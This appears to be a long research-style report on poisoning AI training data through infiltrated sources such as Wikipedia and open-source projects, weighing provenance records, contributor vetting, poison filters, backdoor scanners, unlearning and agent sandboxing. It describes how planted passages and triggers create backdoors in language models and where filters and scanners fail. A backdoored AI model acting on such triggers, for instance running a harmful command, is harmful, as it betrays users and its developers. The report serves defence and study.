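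Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. They tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had used this attack and found none.

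Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that users could discard any image that had changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study did so. But hashes help only if people check them. Two older collections of face images already had hashes, but almost none of the programs people used to download the images checked them. Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the most popular download program. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

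A strict check also rejects images that someone has only resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Discarding the rest would have removed 62 percent of the available images, probably almost all of them harmless. A hash that tolerates small edits would keep more, but an attacker could design a malicious image with a matching hash.

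This attack is less of a threat to text corpora such as Dolma 3, whose makers distribute the text itself. Hashes would show whether anyone had altered the text after it was collected, but an infiltrator's contribution would already be in it by then.

### Tracing an exposed account

Once editors expose an infiltrator, a developer needs to know which parts of the corpus came from the infiltrator's account. Wikipedia's public article histories list the number of each saved revision and the account that saved it. A developer who copied these details with the text and kept them through every later step could search the corpus for that account.

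Suppose editors discover that an account called Heron52 has spent three years adding false claims to articles about canals, 400 passages in all. The developer's record for one of them might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Article and revision | Lock gate, revision 81204377 | Finds the original text and its context |
| Account that added the passage | Heron52 | Finds the account's other passages |
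| Date copied | 1 March 2026 | Shows which later corrections the corpus missed |
| Hash of the passage | 9f3c… | Finds exact copies from other sites |
| Made from | – | Links rewritten text to its original |

A search for Heron52 finds only 280 of the 400 passages, because editors had removed the rest before the snapshot. Searching for the hashes of those 280 finds 35 exact copies from other websites. The last field leads to 90 quiz questions that a language model wrote from the passages. The developer can remove all 405 items before the next training run and identify the existing models that trained on them.

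The search also helps the developer roughly gauge the risk. At 100 tokens each, the 405 items contain about 40,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the text that made models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Without the records, the developer would have to list the false claims and search the whole corpus for each one.

A snapshot of current articles records only the account that saved each article's latest revision, and that editor may have only fixed a comma. To find out who added a sentence, the developer has to compare earlier revisions, which means processing a far larger edit history. Even then, a simple comparison will attribute Heron52's paragraph to an honest editor if that editor moved it to another article.

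Parts of such a system already exist. Cesarano and Monperrus describe two tools, DVC and lakeFS, that give each version of a dataset a permanent reference. A developer can use them to identify which version a model trained on, but still needs separate records of who wrote each passage. BigCode lets developers have their files removed from the code dataset The Stack, so it must have a way to match files to their owners. The same method could help find the files of an account exposed as malicious. The author named on a commit may be false, so a corpus builder should also record which account uploaded it, where the host provides this.

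### What copying and rewriting destroy

A record is easily separated from its text. The table shows what would still connect a passage to Heron52 if other people, or the developer's own software, reused it.

| Reuse | What can still identify it |
|---|---|
| Exact copy on another site | The hash |
| Copy with small changes | A search for near-duplicates |
| Paraphrase or translation by a stranger | Only the claim itself |
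| Rewriting by the developer's own model | A link to the original, if the developer kept one |

Even removing duplicates can separate a passage from its provenance record. If a corpus contains both a Wikipedia passage and a copy from another site, the software may delete the Wikipedia version along with its record. Developers can avoid this by attaching the records of all deleted copies to the one they keep.

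Good provenance records matter more when training data includes synthetic text, such as the Wikipedia questions and answers in Olmo 3's midtraining. Planted claims about brands often survived rewriting in Graf and colleagues' simulation, but a hash of the original would match none of the rewritten documents. The developer controls the rewriting and can save a link to each source, but a model may combine dozens of sources in one answer. If the developer lists them all, a great deal of good text could be discarded whenever one source's author is exposed.

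Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent this kind of history, in which one item has many sources, the process is partly random and several organisations take part. They also point out that developers can't reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a hash can't confirm that a model came from the corpus and procedure named in its attestation. Malka could compare two builds of xz, but nobody can check a language model this way, so outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what went into it.

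Poor records already make it hard to trace the effects of bad data. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset.

### What the records cost

Storing provenance records is the smallest problem. At 200 bytes each, records for the 9.7 billion web pages left in Olmo's data after duplicates were removed would take up about 2 terabytes, which would fit on a single hard drive. By comparison, the images listed in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. Records for individual passages would need more space, but still little for a company that trains language models.

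The engineering is harder, because every program that cleans, splits, merges or rewrites the text has to pass the record on. One program that drops a field can make all the earlier work useless. In software, SLSA's higher levels also take more work, and Build Level 3 usually requires major changes to an existing build service. SLSA acknowledges that few organisations can check every attestation for all the software they depend on, and suggests that a trusted verifier check them and publish one signed summary. This saves work but gives everyone another organisation to trust.

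Keeping account names also creates a privacy risk. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, but a searchable copy that linked each volunteer to everything they had written would help a government find its critics. The Wikimedia Foundation has already reported physical harm to some Chinese-language users.

Replacing usernames with ordinary hashes would give little protection, because anyone could hash Wikipedia's public list of usernames and look for matches. A developer could instead compute the hashes with a secret key. After editors exposed Heron52, the developer could compute that account's hash and search the dataset for it. Someone who stole only the dataset could not read the usernames, but an insider with the key could.

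Permanent records also conflict with requests for deletion. SLSA lets projects remove material from their history without a public trace when the law or someone's privacy requires it. In Git, which most projects use to track changes, removing one revision changes the identifiers of all the revisions built on it, so a corpus builder's references to those revisions may stop working.

### Should developers publish the details?

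Outsiders can audit a corpus only if they can see what is in it. The Stanford researchers could examine LAION-5B because its list of addresses was public. Researchers could count state media articles in FineWeb because its makers had released the text. A company that keeps its corpus secret asks the public to trust that its staff have looked for planted material and would report it.

The same details can help attackers. In Carlini and colleagues' attack on image datasets, the attacker uses the published list of addresses to choose which websites to buy. An infiltrator can also study published filters to get text past them, and search a published corpus to check whether a planted passage survived. Attackers otherwise get little such feedback. But keeping these details secret gives limited protection to sources like Wikipedia, because an infiltrator can assume most developers use them.

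A developer could put a single hash of the whole corpus in a public log before training and show the contents only to approved auditors. Outsiders could not use that hash to look for a particular passage, whereas if the developer published a hash of every document, an infiltrator could hash their own passage and look for it in the list. The auditors could confirm that they had received the same corpus the developer logged. Carlini and colleagues proposed transparency logs for public datasets for a similar reason, to stop a maintainer from quietly giving different versions to different users. For a private corpus, the log would still not prove that the developer had trained the model on the data it showed the auditors.

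## Does vetting contributors work, and what does it cost?

A provenance record can show which account wrote a passage, but not why. Wikis, preprint servers and software projects can also vet contributors by checking who may contribute or hold special rights. The usual checks are much better at stopping bulk posters and careless impostors than at stopping patient infiltrators, and they also turn away honest people. Having two people review every change is more promising because nobody has to judge the author's motives, but many projects don't have enough reviewers.

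### Five kinds of check

| Method | What it tests | Against a patient infiltrator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and activity | Time served and work done | Weak | Jia Tan and Zhemao had long records |
| Vouching by members | Whether a trusted person will support the newcomer | Weak | Collin supported Jia Tan |
| Proof of legal identity | Whether a real, named person owns the account | Stops some invented people | Almost none |
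| Detecting linked accounts | Whether one person runs several accounts | Useful only if there are several | Exposed the Woodard and Orangemoody networks |
| Review by two people | The change itself | Strongest of the five | Indirect |

Software can check an account's age and activity without anyone reading the contribution. This is an easy defence against people who open hundreds of accounts and want to use them the same day, but anyone willing to wait will pass. These checks can also replace judging the work itself. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined proposed code changes that maintainers had marked as poor AI output. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that maintainers closed about 98 percent of these 1,786 changes without accepting them, most often without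 giving a reason. It argues that maintainers now use account age and posting patterns as proxies for code quality, which also counts against new human contributors.

Vouching relies on people instead of statistics. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto built a vouching system called *Vouch*, which the terminal program Ghostty uses. A project keeps a text file of approved users, and its members add names by posting a comment. The software can automatically close pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. Members can also denounce a user, and projects can import one another's lists. Hashimoto describes the system as experimental and leaves each project to decide who deserves a vouch.

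A vouch depends on the judgement of the person who gives it, and arXiv's endorsements have the same weakness. By mid-2022 Collin would presumably have vouched for Jia Tan, and a shared list would have passed that trust on to projects whose maintainers had never worked with Jia Tan. Once an infiltrator was exposed, a denunciation could spread just as quickly. Shared lists may therefore be better at limiting damage than at preventing it, although a mistaken denunciation would spread too.

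A passport check would make it harder to invent a contributor, since every account would need a false or borrowed identity. But a state can issue real documents to its own agents, and an honest person may act under threat, as the Wikimedia Foundation feared on Chinese Wikipedia. There seems to be no published trial of legal-identity checks in an open project, so we can only guess how they would affect infiltration.

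Looking for linked accounts has the best record of catching people. It caught the two Wikipedia networks and helped OpenJS staff recognise the suspicious emails of 2024. In the xz case, the accounts that pressed Collin looked more suspicious than Jia Tan's own patches. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) examines whether contribution data could expose malicious personas like Jia Tan. But an infiltrator who uses a single account leaves no links to find, and honest people can look linked, such as two students who may share an internet address because they use the same library network.

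### What a second reviewer adds

Two-person review applies to every change, including those from contributors with a good reputation. *Beneath the Mask* points out that Jia Tan published the backdoored version of xz without another maintainer reviewing it first.

The rule works only if the reviewers are trustworthy, and at the end of 2022 one of the two maintainers listed in xz's readme file was Jia Tan. Reviewers also miss faults. When Linux developers rechecked the University of Minnesota's commits, they found that about one in seven had passed its original review with a fault. That figure doesn't show how many faults the reviewers had stopped, and researchers seem to have barely measured how often a second reviewer catches a deliberate fault.

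A simple calculation suggests that a second reviewer matters more for training text than for software. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing a planted fault, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them notices is:

P(noticed) = 1 − 0.7² = 51%

An intruder who needs one bad release therefore has a 49 percent chance of getting it through. One who needs to plant many passages is much less likely to succeed, since the chance of getting ten in a row through is 0.49¹⁰, or less than 0.1 percent. But reviewers who share a blind spot do not err independently. If nobody on a wiki could read the Russian books that Zhemao cited, a second reviewer would have made little difference. On Wikipedia, the rule would also delay edits that now go live at once.

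Many software projects could not follow the rule either. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026) describes a Reddit user's count of who wrote every change to xz, the command-line program bash and 21 other core projects. Eleven of the 23 relied on one or two people. A larger study, Census III, found that four or fewer developers made 80 percent of the commits in 64 percent of the most used projects, according to Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026). These counts cover who writes code, not who reviews it, so they don't show exactly how many projects lack a second reviewer, though a project with only one active developer clearly lacks one.

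### Why good work proves so little

Volunteers often know one another only by their work, so they base their trust on it, but infiltrators do good work too. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, once listed easy ways to help struggling projects, such as reviewing changes and reproducing bugs. Someone replied that these were "the same steps you need to do to infiltrate an open source project". Another person objected to more gatekeeping, arguing that important projects already struggle to find contributors and that this shortage was how Jia Tan got in.

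Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the problem precise:

odds of infiltration after seeing the record = odds before × (chance an infiltrator has such a record ÷ chance an honest contributor has it)

If honest contributors and infiltrators are equally likely to have two years of good patches, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the record is no evidence of motive. The record could even count slightly against someone, because most volunteers leave and an infiltrator has a reason to stay. Suppose 5 percent of honest newcomers are still active after two years, compared with 50 percent of infiltrators. The fraction is then 10, so if one newcomer in 10,000 is an infiltrator, about one in 1,000 of those who remain will be.

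Those percentages are invented, so they are no reason to treat loyalty as a warning sign. A good record still shows that someone is competent, and it rules out attackers who wouldn't spend two years on useful work, but it can't distinguish a devoted volunteer from someone imitating one.

### One infiltrator among 10,000

The false alarms that would swamp a detector of GitHub abuse are a bigger problem here, because infiltrators are probably much rarer. Suppose a site has 10,000 contributors and one is an infiltrator. A very good check catches 90 percent of infiltrators and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest people. On average, it will flag:

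- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 infiltrators
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 honest people

Anyone the check flags therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of being the infiltrator. If each case takes two hours to investigate, the site's volunteers will spend about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, investigating mostly innocent people. They could still clear the infiltrator, because the record they review would be full of good work.

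The table shows how the numbers change with a different check. The last row assumes the infiltrator is one of 100 people seeking special rights.

| Version of the check | Infiltrators flagged | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1% false alarms | 0.9 | 100 |
| Everyone, 0.1% false alarms | 0.9 | 10 |
| Everyone, two independent checks must agree | 0.81 | 1 |
| Only people seeking special rights, 1% false alarms | 0.9 | 1 |

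Combining two checks is less useful than it looks because real checks are rarely independent. A contributor who hides their location and says little about themselves, perhaps because they live under a hostile government, may be flagged by both. Checking fewer people is easier. English Wikipedia already screens CheckUsers more closely than ordinary editors, and a software project could do the same for anyone who will publish releases.

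This narrower approach protects powerful positions better than it protects training data, because an infiltrator who only wants to plant text on Wikipedia or GitHub may never need the rights that lead to closer screening.

If a flag only leads to a second look at someone's recent edits, a site can tolerate many false alarms, because the check does an honest contributor little harm. A site needs much better evidence before it bans or publicly accuses someone.

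### The restrictions of 2026

Many code projects became less open to strangers in 2026, mainly because of "AI slop", poor submissions that people produce in large numbers with AI tools. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says that contributions now take less effort to create but no less effort to review.

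In February GitHub began letting projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the code. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) recommends the collaborators-only option for critical stages of development, or when a project needs tighter control over who submits changes. Since June, projects can also cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them full access. At the end of June, GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026).

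curl's problem was reports of security flaws. Its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, confirmed 87 of them from April 2019 and paid more than $100,000. More than 15 percent of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, and Stenberg blamed AI slop. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent reports. It also moved reporting to GitHub, which daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) soon called a mistake and reversed.

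The reports curl received then improved. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in April that the slop reports had stopped and that curl was getting more and more good ones, almost all made with AI's help. But good reports also take time to handle. In October curl began dealing with low- and medium-severity flaws in public because its security team was close to overwhelmed.

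### Do the restrictions stop infiltrators?

Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits address the volume of submissions but leave the problem of trust unsolved. Trusted accounts published the malicious versions in both the xz and Shai-Hulud attacks. After Shai-Hulud, CISA advised developers to replace their credentials and secure their logins, but did not suggest restricting outsiders' pull requests.

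Chiang concedes that refusing outside patches would have stopped Jia Tan at the first step. But Chiang expects limits on outside contributions only to delay a patient attacker, and points out that closing a project to outsiders still leaves an exhausted maintainer without a colleague. Chiang thinks projects lack reviewers and careful control over who can merge code and publish releases.

This is largely right about GitHub's settings, because most of them exempt established users. On 28 October 2026 GitHub added automatic exemptions from the cap for accounts above a certain age or with enough accepted work in the project. Projects choose the thresholds, but a patient infiltrator could meet almost any of them. A cap might also help infiltrators by reducing the competition for maintainers' attention.

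The strongest argument for the restrictions is that they save maintainers' time. Nicholas Tindle, who works on the AI agent project AutoGPT, told GitHub that the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. Collin was overworked when unknown accounts began demanding a new maintainer, and he might have found it easier to refuse if he had been less exhausted. The benefit depends on maintainers spending the saved time on review.

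Limiting contributors' permissions helps more directly than limiting their submissions. Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages, let anyone join and gave every member permission to change its projects' code. Over ten years it had 3,135 members and maintained 84 projects. In March 2026 it closed to new members and announced that it was shutting down, because a flood of AI-generated submissions had made this openness unsafe. An infiltrator could have gained access to the code simply by joining, so ending automatic access removed that opportunity.

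### Lost newcomers

GitHub makes its restrictions optional because it acknowledges that they can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. Wikipedia's experience suggests that the effect on newcomers can be large. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007 when *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) found that fewer good newcomers were staying. It linked this to stricter quality control and to the automated tools that editors used to reject changes.

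*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison, of 136 wikis before and after they suddenly began to require accounts. The requirement prevented many poor contributions but even more good ones. Even people who already had accounts contributed less. Creating an account takes a minute or two, so asking for a passport or a personal recommendation would probably put off more people.

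Closed projects can still last. SQLite, a widely used database program, takes patches only from people who sign a statement placing their work in the public domain, and the developers of the programming language Lua ask outsiders not to send pull requests. Both have small, established teams. A project with one tired maintainer, by contrast, is most likely to find a second reviewer among today's newcomers. Keeping them out could leave open the same role that Jia Tan filled.

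Identity checks are especially risky for contributors who need a pseudonym. A file linking their usernames to passports would endanger them more than a searchable record of their edits, because it would contain their real names. A site could delete the documents after checking them, but contributors would have to trust it to do so. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people would leave, and those most at risk have good reason not to answer a survey.

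### Suspicion by nationality

Some companies screen contributors by their employers and foreign connections. Strider (2025), an intelligence firm that sells a tool for this, argues that organisations should look at who writes code as well as what it does. Defense One (2025) reports that Strider found more than 20 percent of contributors to openvino-genai, software for running AI models on consumer devices, had connections or work relationships considered national security risks. One contributor had worked for a Russian company under US sanctions.

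Having worked for a particular employer is not evidence that a contributor has planted anything. If a similar check flagged 20 percent of the 10,000 contributors in the earlier example, it would put about 2,000 honest people under suspicion and catch at most one infiltrator. A defence contractor might still use such a list to decide which code to inspect first. Using it to exclude contributors would penalise people for where they come from or have worked, and a state-backed infiltrator could pass the check with an invented background. Nobody has established Jia Tan's nationality, so it is unclear whether the check would have flagged that account.

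### The work falls on maintainers

Every check that needs human judgement gives maintainers more to do. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers for a report published in October 2026. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, summarises the results:

- Respondents estimated that 25 percent of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31 percent.
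- In those large projects, 64 percent of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.
- Burnout had replaced code quality as the large projects' main concern.
- Across all projects, 71 percent of maintainers said AI had made it easier to contribute.

These are people's own estimates, not counts of pull requests. Zorz adds that maintainers generally check AI-assisted code by reading it or by trusting contributors they know, and that about a quarter have no check. Trusting familiar contributors is understandable when the queue is long, but it gives infiltrators the easier review that their years of useful work were meant to earn. Three-quarters of maintainers also use AI tools when vetting submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. This could reduce the effort of a second review, though a summary may leave out the malicious line.

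### Paying for review

The two-person rule fails most often because projects have too few people, and money can buy people's time. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) makes the general case for funding with the example of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites. PHP's security team has had to sort through more than a hundred invalid or unreproducible reports while fixing real flaws. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two poorly paid maintainers, and it treats this as a security threat.

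Funding for open-source foundations is uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites an article for the Association for Computing Machinery which reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer work and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million. The article also cites a Harvard estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

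The Open Source Pledge tries to collect more by asking companies to pay maintainers $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Its organiser says in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that it has raised $7.2 million in around two years. If a full-time reviewer cost $150,000 a year, that would pay for 24 reviewers over the two years. This would make a big difference to a few dozen small projects, but it is very little for all the software that companies depend on.

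Pay would help most where one unpaid person does everything, as Collin did at xz. A paid colleague could have answered the complaints about slow patches and reviewed Jia Tan's releases. On Wikipedia, a few paid specialists could check obscure foreign sources like those Zhemao cited. There seems to be no trial showing that paid projects suffer less infiltration, so the argument for pay is based on how the known cases happened.

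An employer can reasonably ask a paid reviewer for proof of identity, and would need to check only a few applicants rather than thousands of volunteers. But a paid job with release rights would also attract infiltrators, so someone else should still review the reviewer's changes.

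## What can model developers do about text they cannot trust?

Even well-paid reviewers will miss some planted text, and model developers have no say in how Wikipedia or a small software project reviews contributions. But they can decide how much text to take from each source, how to test the finished model, and what the model may do on a user's computer. These choices prevent harmful commands much better than they prevent false beliefs.

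### Choosing and weighting sources

The simplest precaution is to take less text from places where anyone can post. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that allow comments without an account, or giving them less weight in training. Halving a page's weight halves the amount of both planted and honest text that a model gets from it.

Wikipedia, arXiv and popular code projects would do well under this rule because they have reviewers or moderators, but an infiltrator would also target them. The developers of Soofi S trained it on English Wikipedia seven times, so 36 planted passages would have given the model 252 exposures. Repeated passages may not work as well as separate documents, but the repetition is unlikely to hurt the attacker. A developer could limit the risk by repeating only passages that have remained in place for years.

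Comments need separate treatment because current filters usually score a whole page, and a short comment barely changes the score of a 1,000-word article. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before scoring, or filtering them separately. This would block much of the route they studied, but it would also discard useful discussion, such as a reader's correction to a recipe. It would not stop a false paragraph in an encyclopedia article.

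They also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. A developer could apply this to Wikipedia by keeping only sentences that appear in two snapshots a year apart. That would remove most vandalism, as a delayed snapshot would, but not the parts of Zhemao's invented history that stood for much longer. It would also remove a year of honest corrections and new articles.

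### Limiting each contributor

Developers can limit the text they take from each account, since an infiltrator's main weakness is the quantity of text they can supply. Suppose a developer uses at most 50,000 tokens from any Wikipedia account, or about 80 average articles. The documents that made models produce gibberish contained 420,000 tokens, so an infiltrator would need nine accounts to match them. Matching the 100 million tokens that taught an agent to run a harmful command would take 2,000 accounts.

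A limit on text from each account works only if extra accounts are hard to get. An attacker could open nine new ones in an afternoon, so the developer would also need a shared limit for all text from new accounts. To escape the shared limit, each of the nine would then need its own history of useful work.

The developer would also need a record of who wrote each passage, and would lose much of what the most productive honest editors have written. Code is harder, because many people contribute to a large project and the author's name on a change can be false. Nobody seems to have published a test of such limits, so their effect on poisoning and model quality is unknown.

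### Why poison filters must miss so little

A poison filter tries to recognise planted text and remove it before training. Its recall is the share of planted documents it catches. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor. If an attacker gets *N* documents as far as the filter, the recall needed to leave only 100 is:

required recall = 1 − 100/*N*

| Planted documents | Recall needed to leave 100 |
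|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

An attacker who posts in bulk can defeat a good filter by posting more, which is one reason Hu and colleagues say filters need near-perfect recall. A lone infiltrator can't do this as easily. If years of work yield only 250 passages, even a filter that catches 60 percent of them could make the attack fail.

Filters can catch crude poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a poisoning method that did not disguise its documents, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

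Poisoned text that resembles its surroundings is much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The anomaly detectors flagged the most unusual 2 percent of examples. Most filter set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed the majority, with an F1 score of 0.378.

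Removing more data doesn't necessarily help. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the researchers removed the half of a training set that the model found hardest to predict. This removed 48 percent of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half the set at random would have.

These two tests used small fine-tuning datasets. A pretraining corpus is far more varied, which probably makes an odd passage harder to pick out. But false alarms do less harm here than in contributor vetting, because nobody is wrongly accused. If a filter wrongly discarded 0.1 percent of the 9.7 billion web pages left in Olmo's data after duplicates were removed, the developer would lose 9.7 million good pages. The loss would matter more if it fell mainly on a small language or an unusual subject.

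Developers can also look for patterns that many examples share, instead of judging each one alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for collections of captioned images and adjusts how much to remove without knowing how much is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removed good data from collections that contained no poison. The paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter as an important limitation.

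### Rewriting the text

In Graf and colleagues' simulation, rewriting web pages with a language model removed almost all of the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims favouring one brand. When they tested harmful answers paired with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70 percent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 percent. Rewriting can therefore break the link between a trigger and a behaviour while leaving the behaviour in the data.

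That trigger was a meaningless string, which a model is likely to drop when rewriting text. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was an ordinary file path, and Graf and colleagues did not test whether similar text would survive rewriting.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious reason for doubt. It describes an attack that builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that doesn't mention them. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The paper recommends examining the finished model as well as its data.

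### Searching a finished model

Ordinary malware scanners can find harmful code hidden in a language model's files, but they won't find a backdoor the model has learned, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for backdoors, which relies on models memorising poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects what it writes under 510 settings. It then searches this text for recurring strings and tests whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making its next words unusually predictable. Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without the most suspicious strings.

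The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant result but notes that the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also studied backdoors learned in fine-tuning. A model trained on each planted passage only once, among trillions of tokens, might not memorize it well enough to reproduce it.

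The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers, but a trigger can also be a meaning that can be worded in many ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to imitate the internal activity of a suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

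One of the researchers' backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, then scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are at the top. The method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, which they considered typical of any large collection of prompts, but a real defender's collection might not contain them.

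The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A developer's previous model may be a poor choice, because it could have learned the same backdoor from the same Wikipedia snapshot.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what a defender could find if they knew which behaviour to look for but not what triggered it. Automated searches that adjusted a string step by step never recovered the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

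Trying candidates one at a time worked better. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17. But the researchers had included it in a pool of about 24,000 other tokens, which is easier than finding a trigger from nothing. A pool of all two-token combinations would have 576 million candidates. With some models, so many random strings produced the unwanted behaviour that the real trigger didn't stand out, and in one test it ranked 345th.

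Some of the models had no trigger string and were negative about a famous person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack in their collection to detect, because a defender has to guess which person is targeted. One possible clue is that scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 percent in models trained to be negative, while average scores on general tests barely changed. But a legitimate change in training could also shift the truthfulness score.

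### Training the backdoor away

Clean training can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but it doesn't always. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning completely removed a simple backdoor from one small model and nearly removed it from another, but a backdoor designed to last survived almost intact. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes for agents ranging from complete erasure to full persistence. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether the backdoor is gone.

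Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) describe a more promising idea in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Training a model to ignore one backdoor's trigger often weakened its other backdoors too. They tested this on eight backdoors, most of which they had planted themselves, in six models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one model, removing the backdoor that switched its output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text without triggers had no effect, so the model wasn't simply forgetting.

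Developers could therefore plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, hoping this also removes an attacker's. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. That is discouraging for agents, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor also produced a fixed string. The backdoors in the study also had similar triggers, each made of three unusual words, and an attacker's trigger might be less similar to the developer's.

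Another specialised method, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses difficult prompts, can make backdoors harder to detect, according to earlier work cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

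Cutting out parts of the model does more damage. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from models trained to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. The attack's success rate fell from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Heavier cuts reduced the models' knowledge scores to chance and strengthened a different backdoor that produced negative answers.

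One difficulty is that the parts of a model that detect a trigger can differ from the parts that act on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified language-switching triggers almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it.

Retraining without the planted text is the surest remedy if the developer can identify that text. The amount of retraining depends on when the text first entered training. If it appeared only in Olmo 3's midtraining, the team could restart from a copy of the model saved before that stage, then repeat its 100 billion tokens and post-training. If it was scattered through pretraining, the team might have to repeat most of that stage's 5.9 trillion tokens, even when restarting from an early copy.

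### Limiting what an agent can do

Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever sets off a backdoor, the agent still has to issue a command, and the software around it can block that command.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts holiday photos doesn't need the user's passwords or an internet connection. Sandboxing runs the agent in an isolated environment, so a harmful program can't reach the rest of the computer. The software can also ask a person to confirm risky steps, such as running a program the agent has just downloaded.

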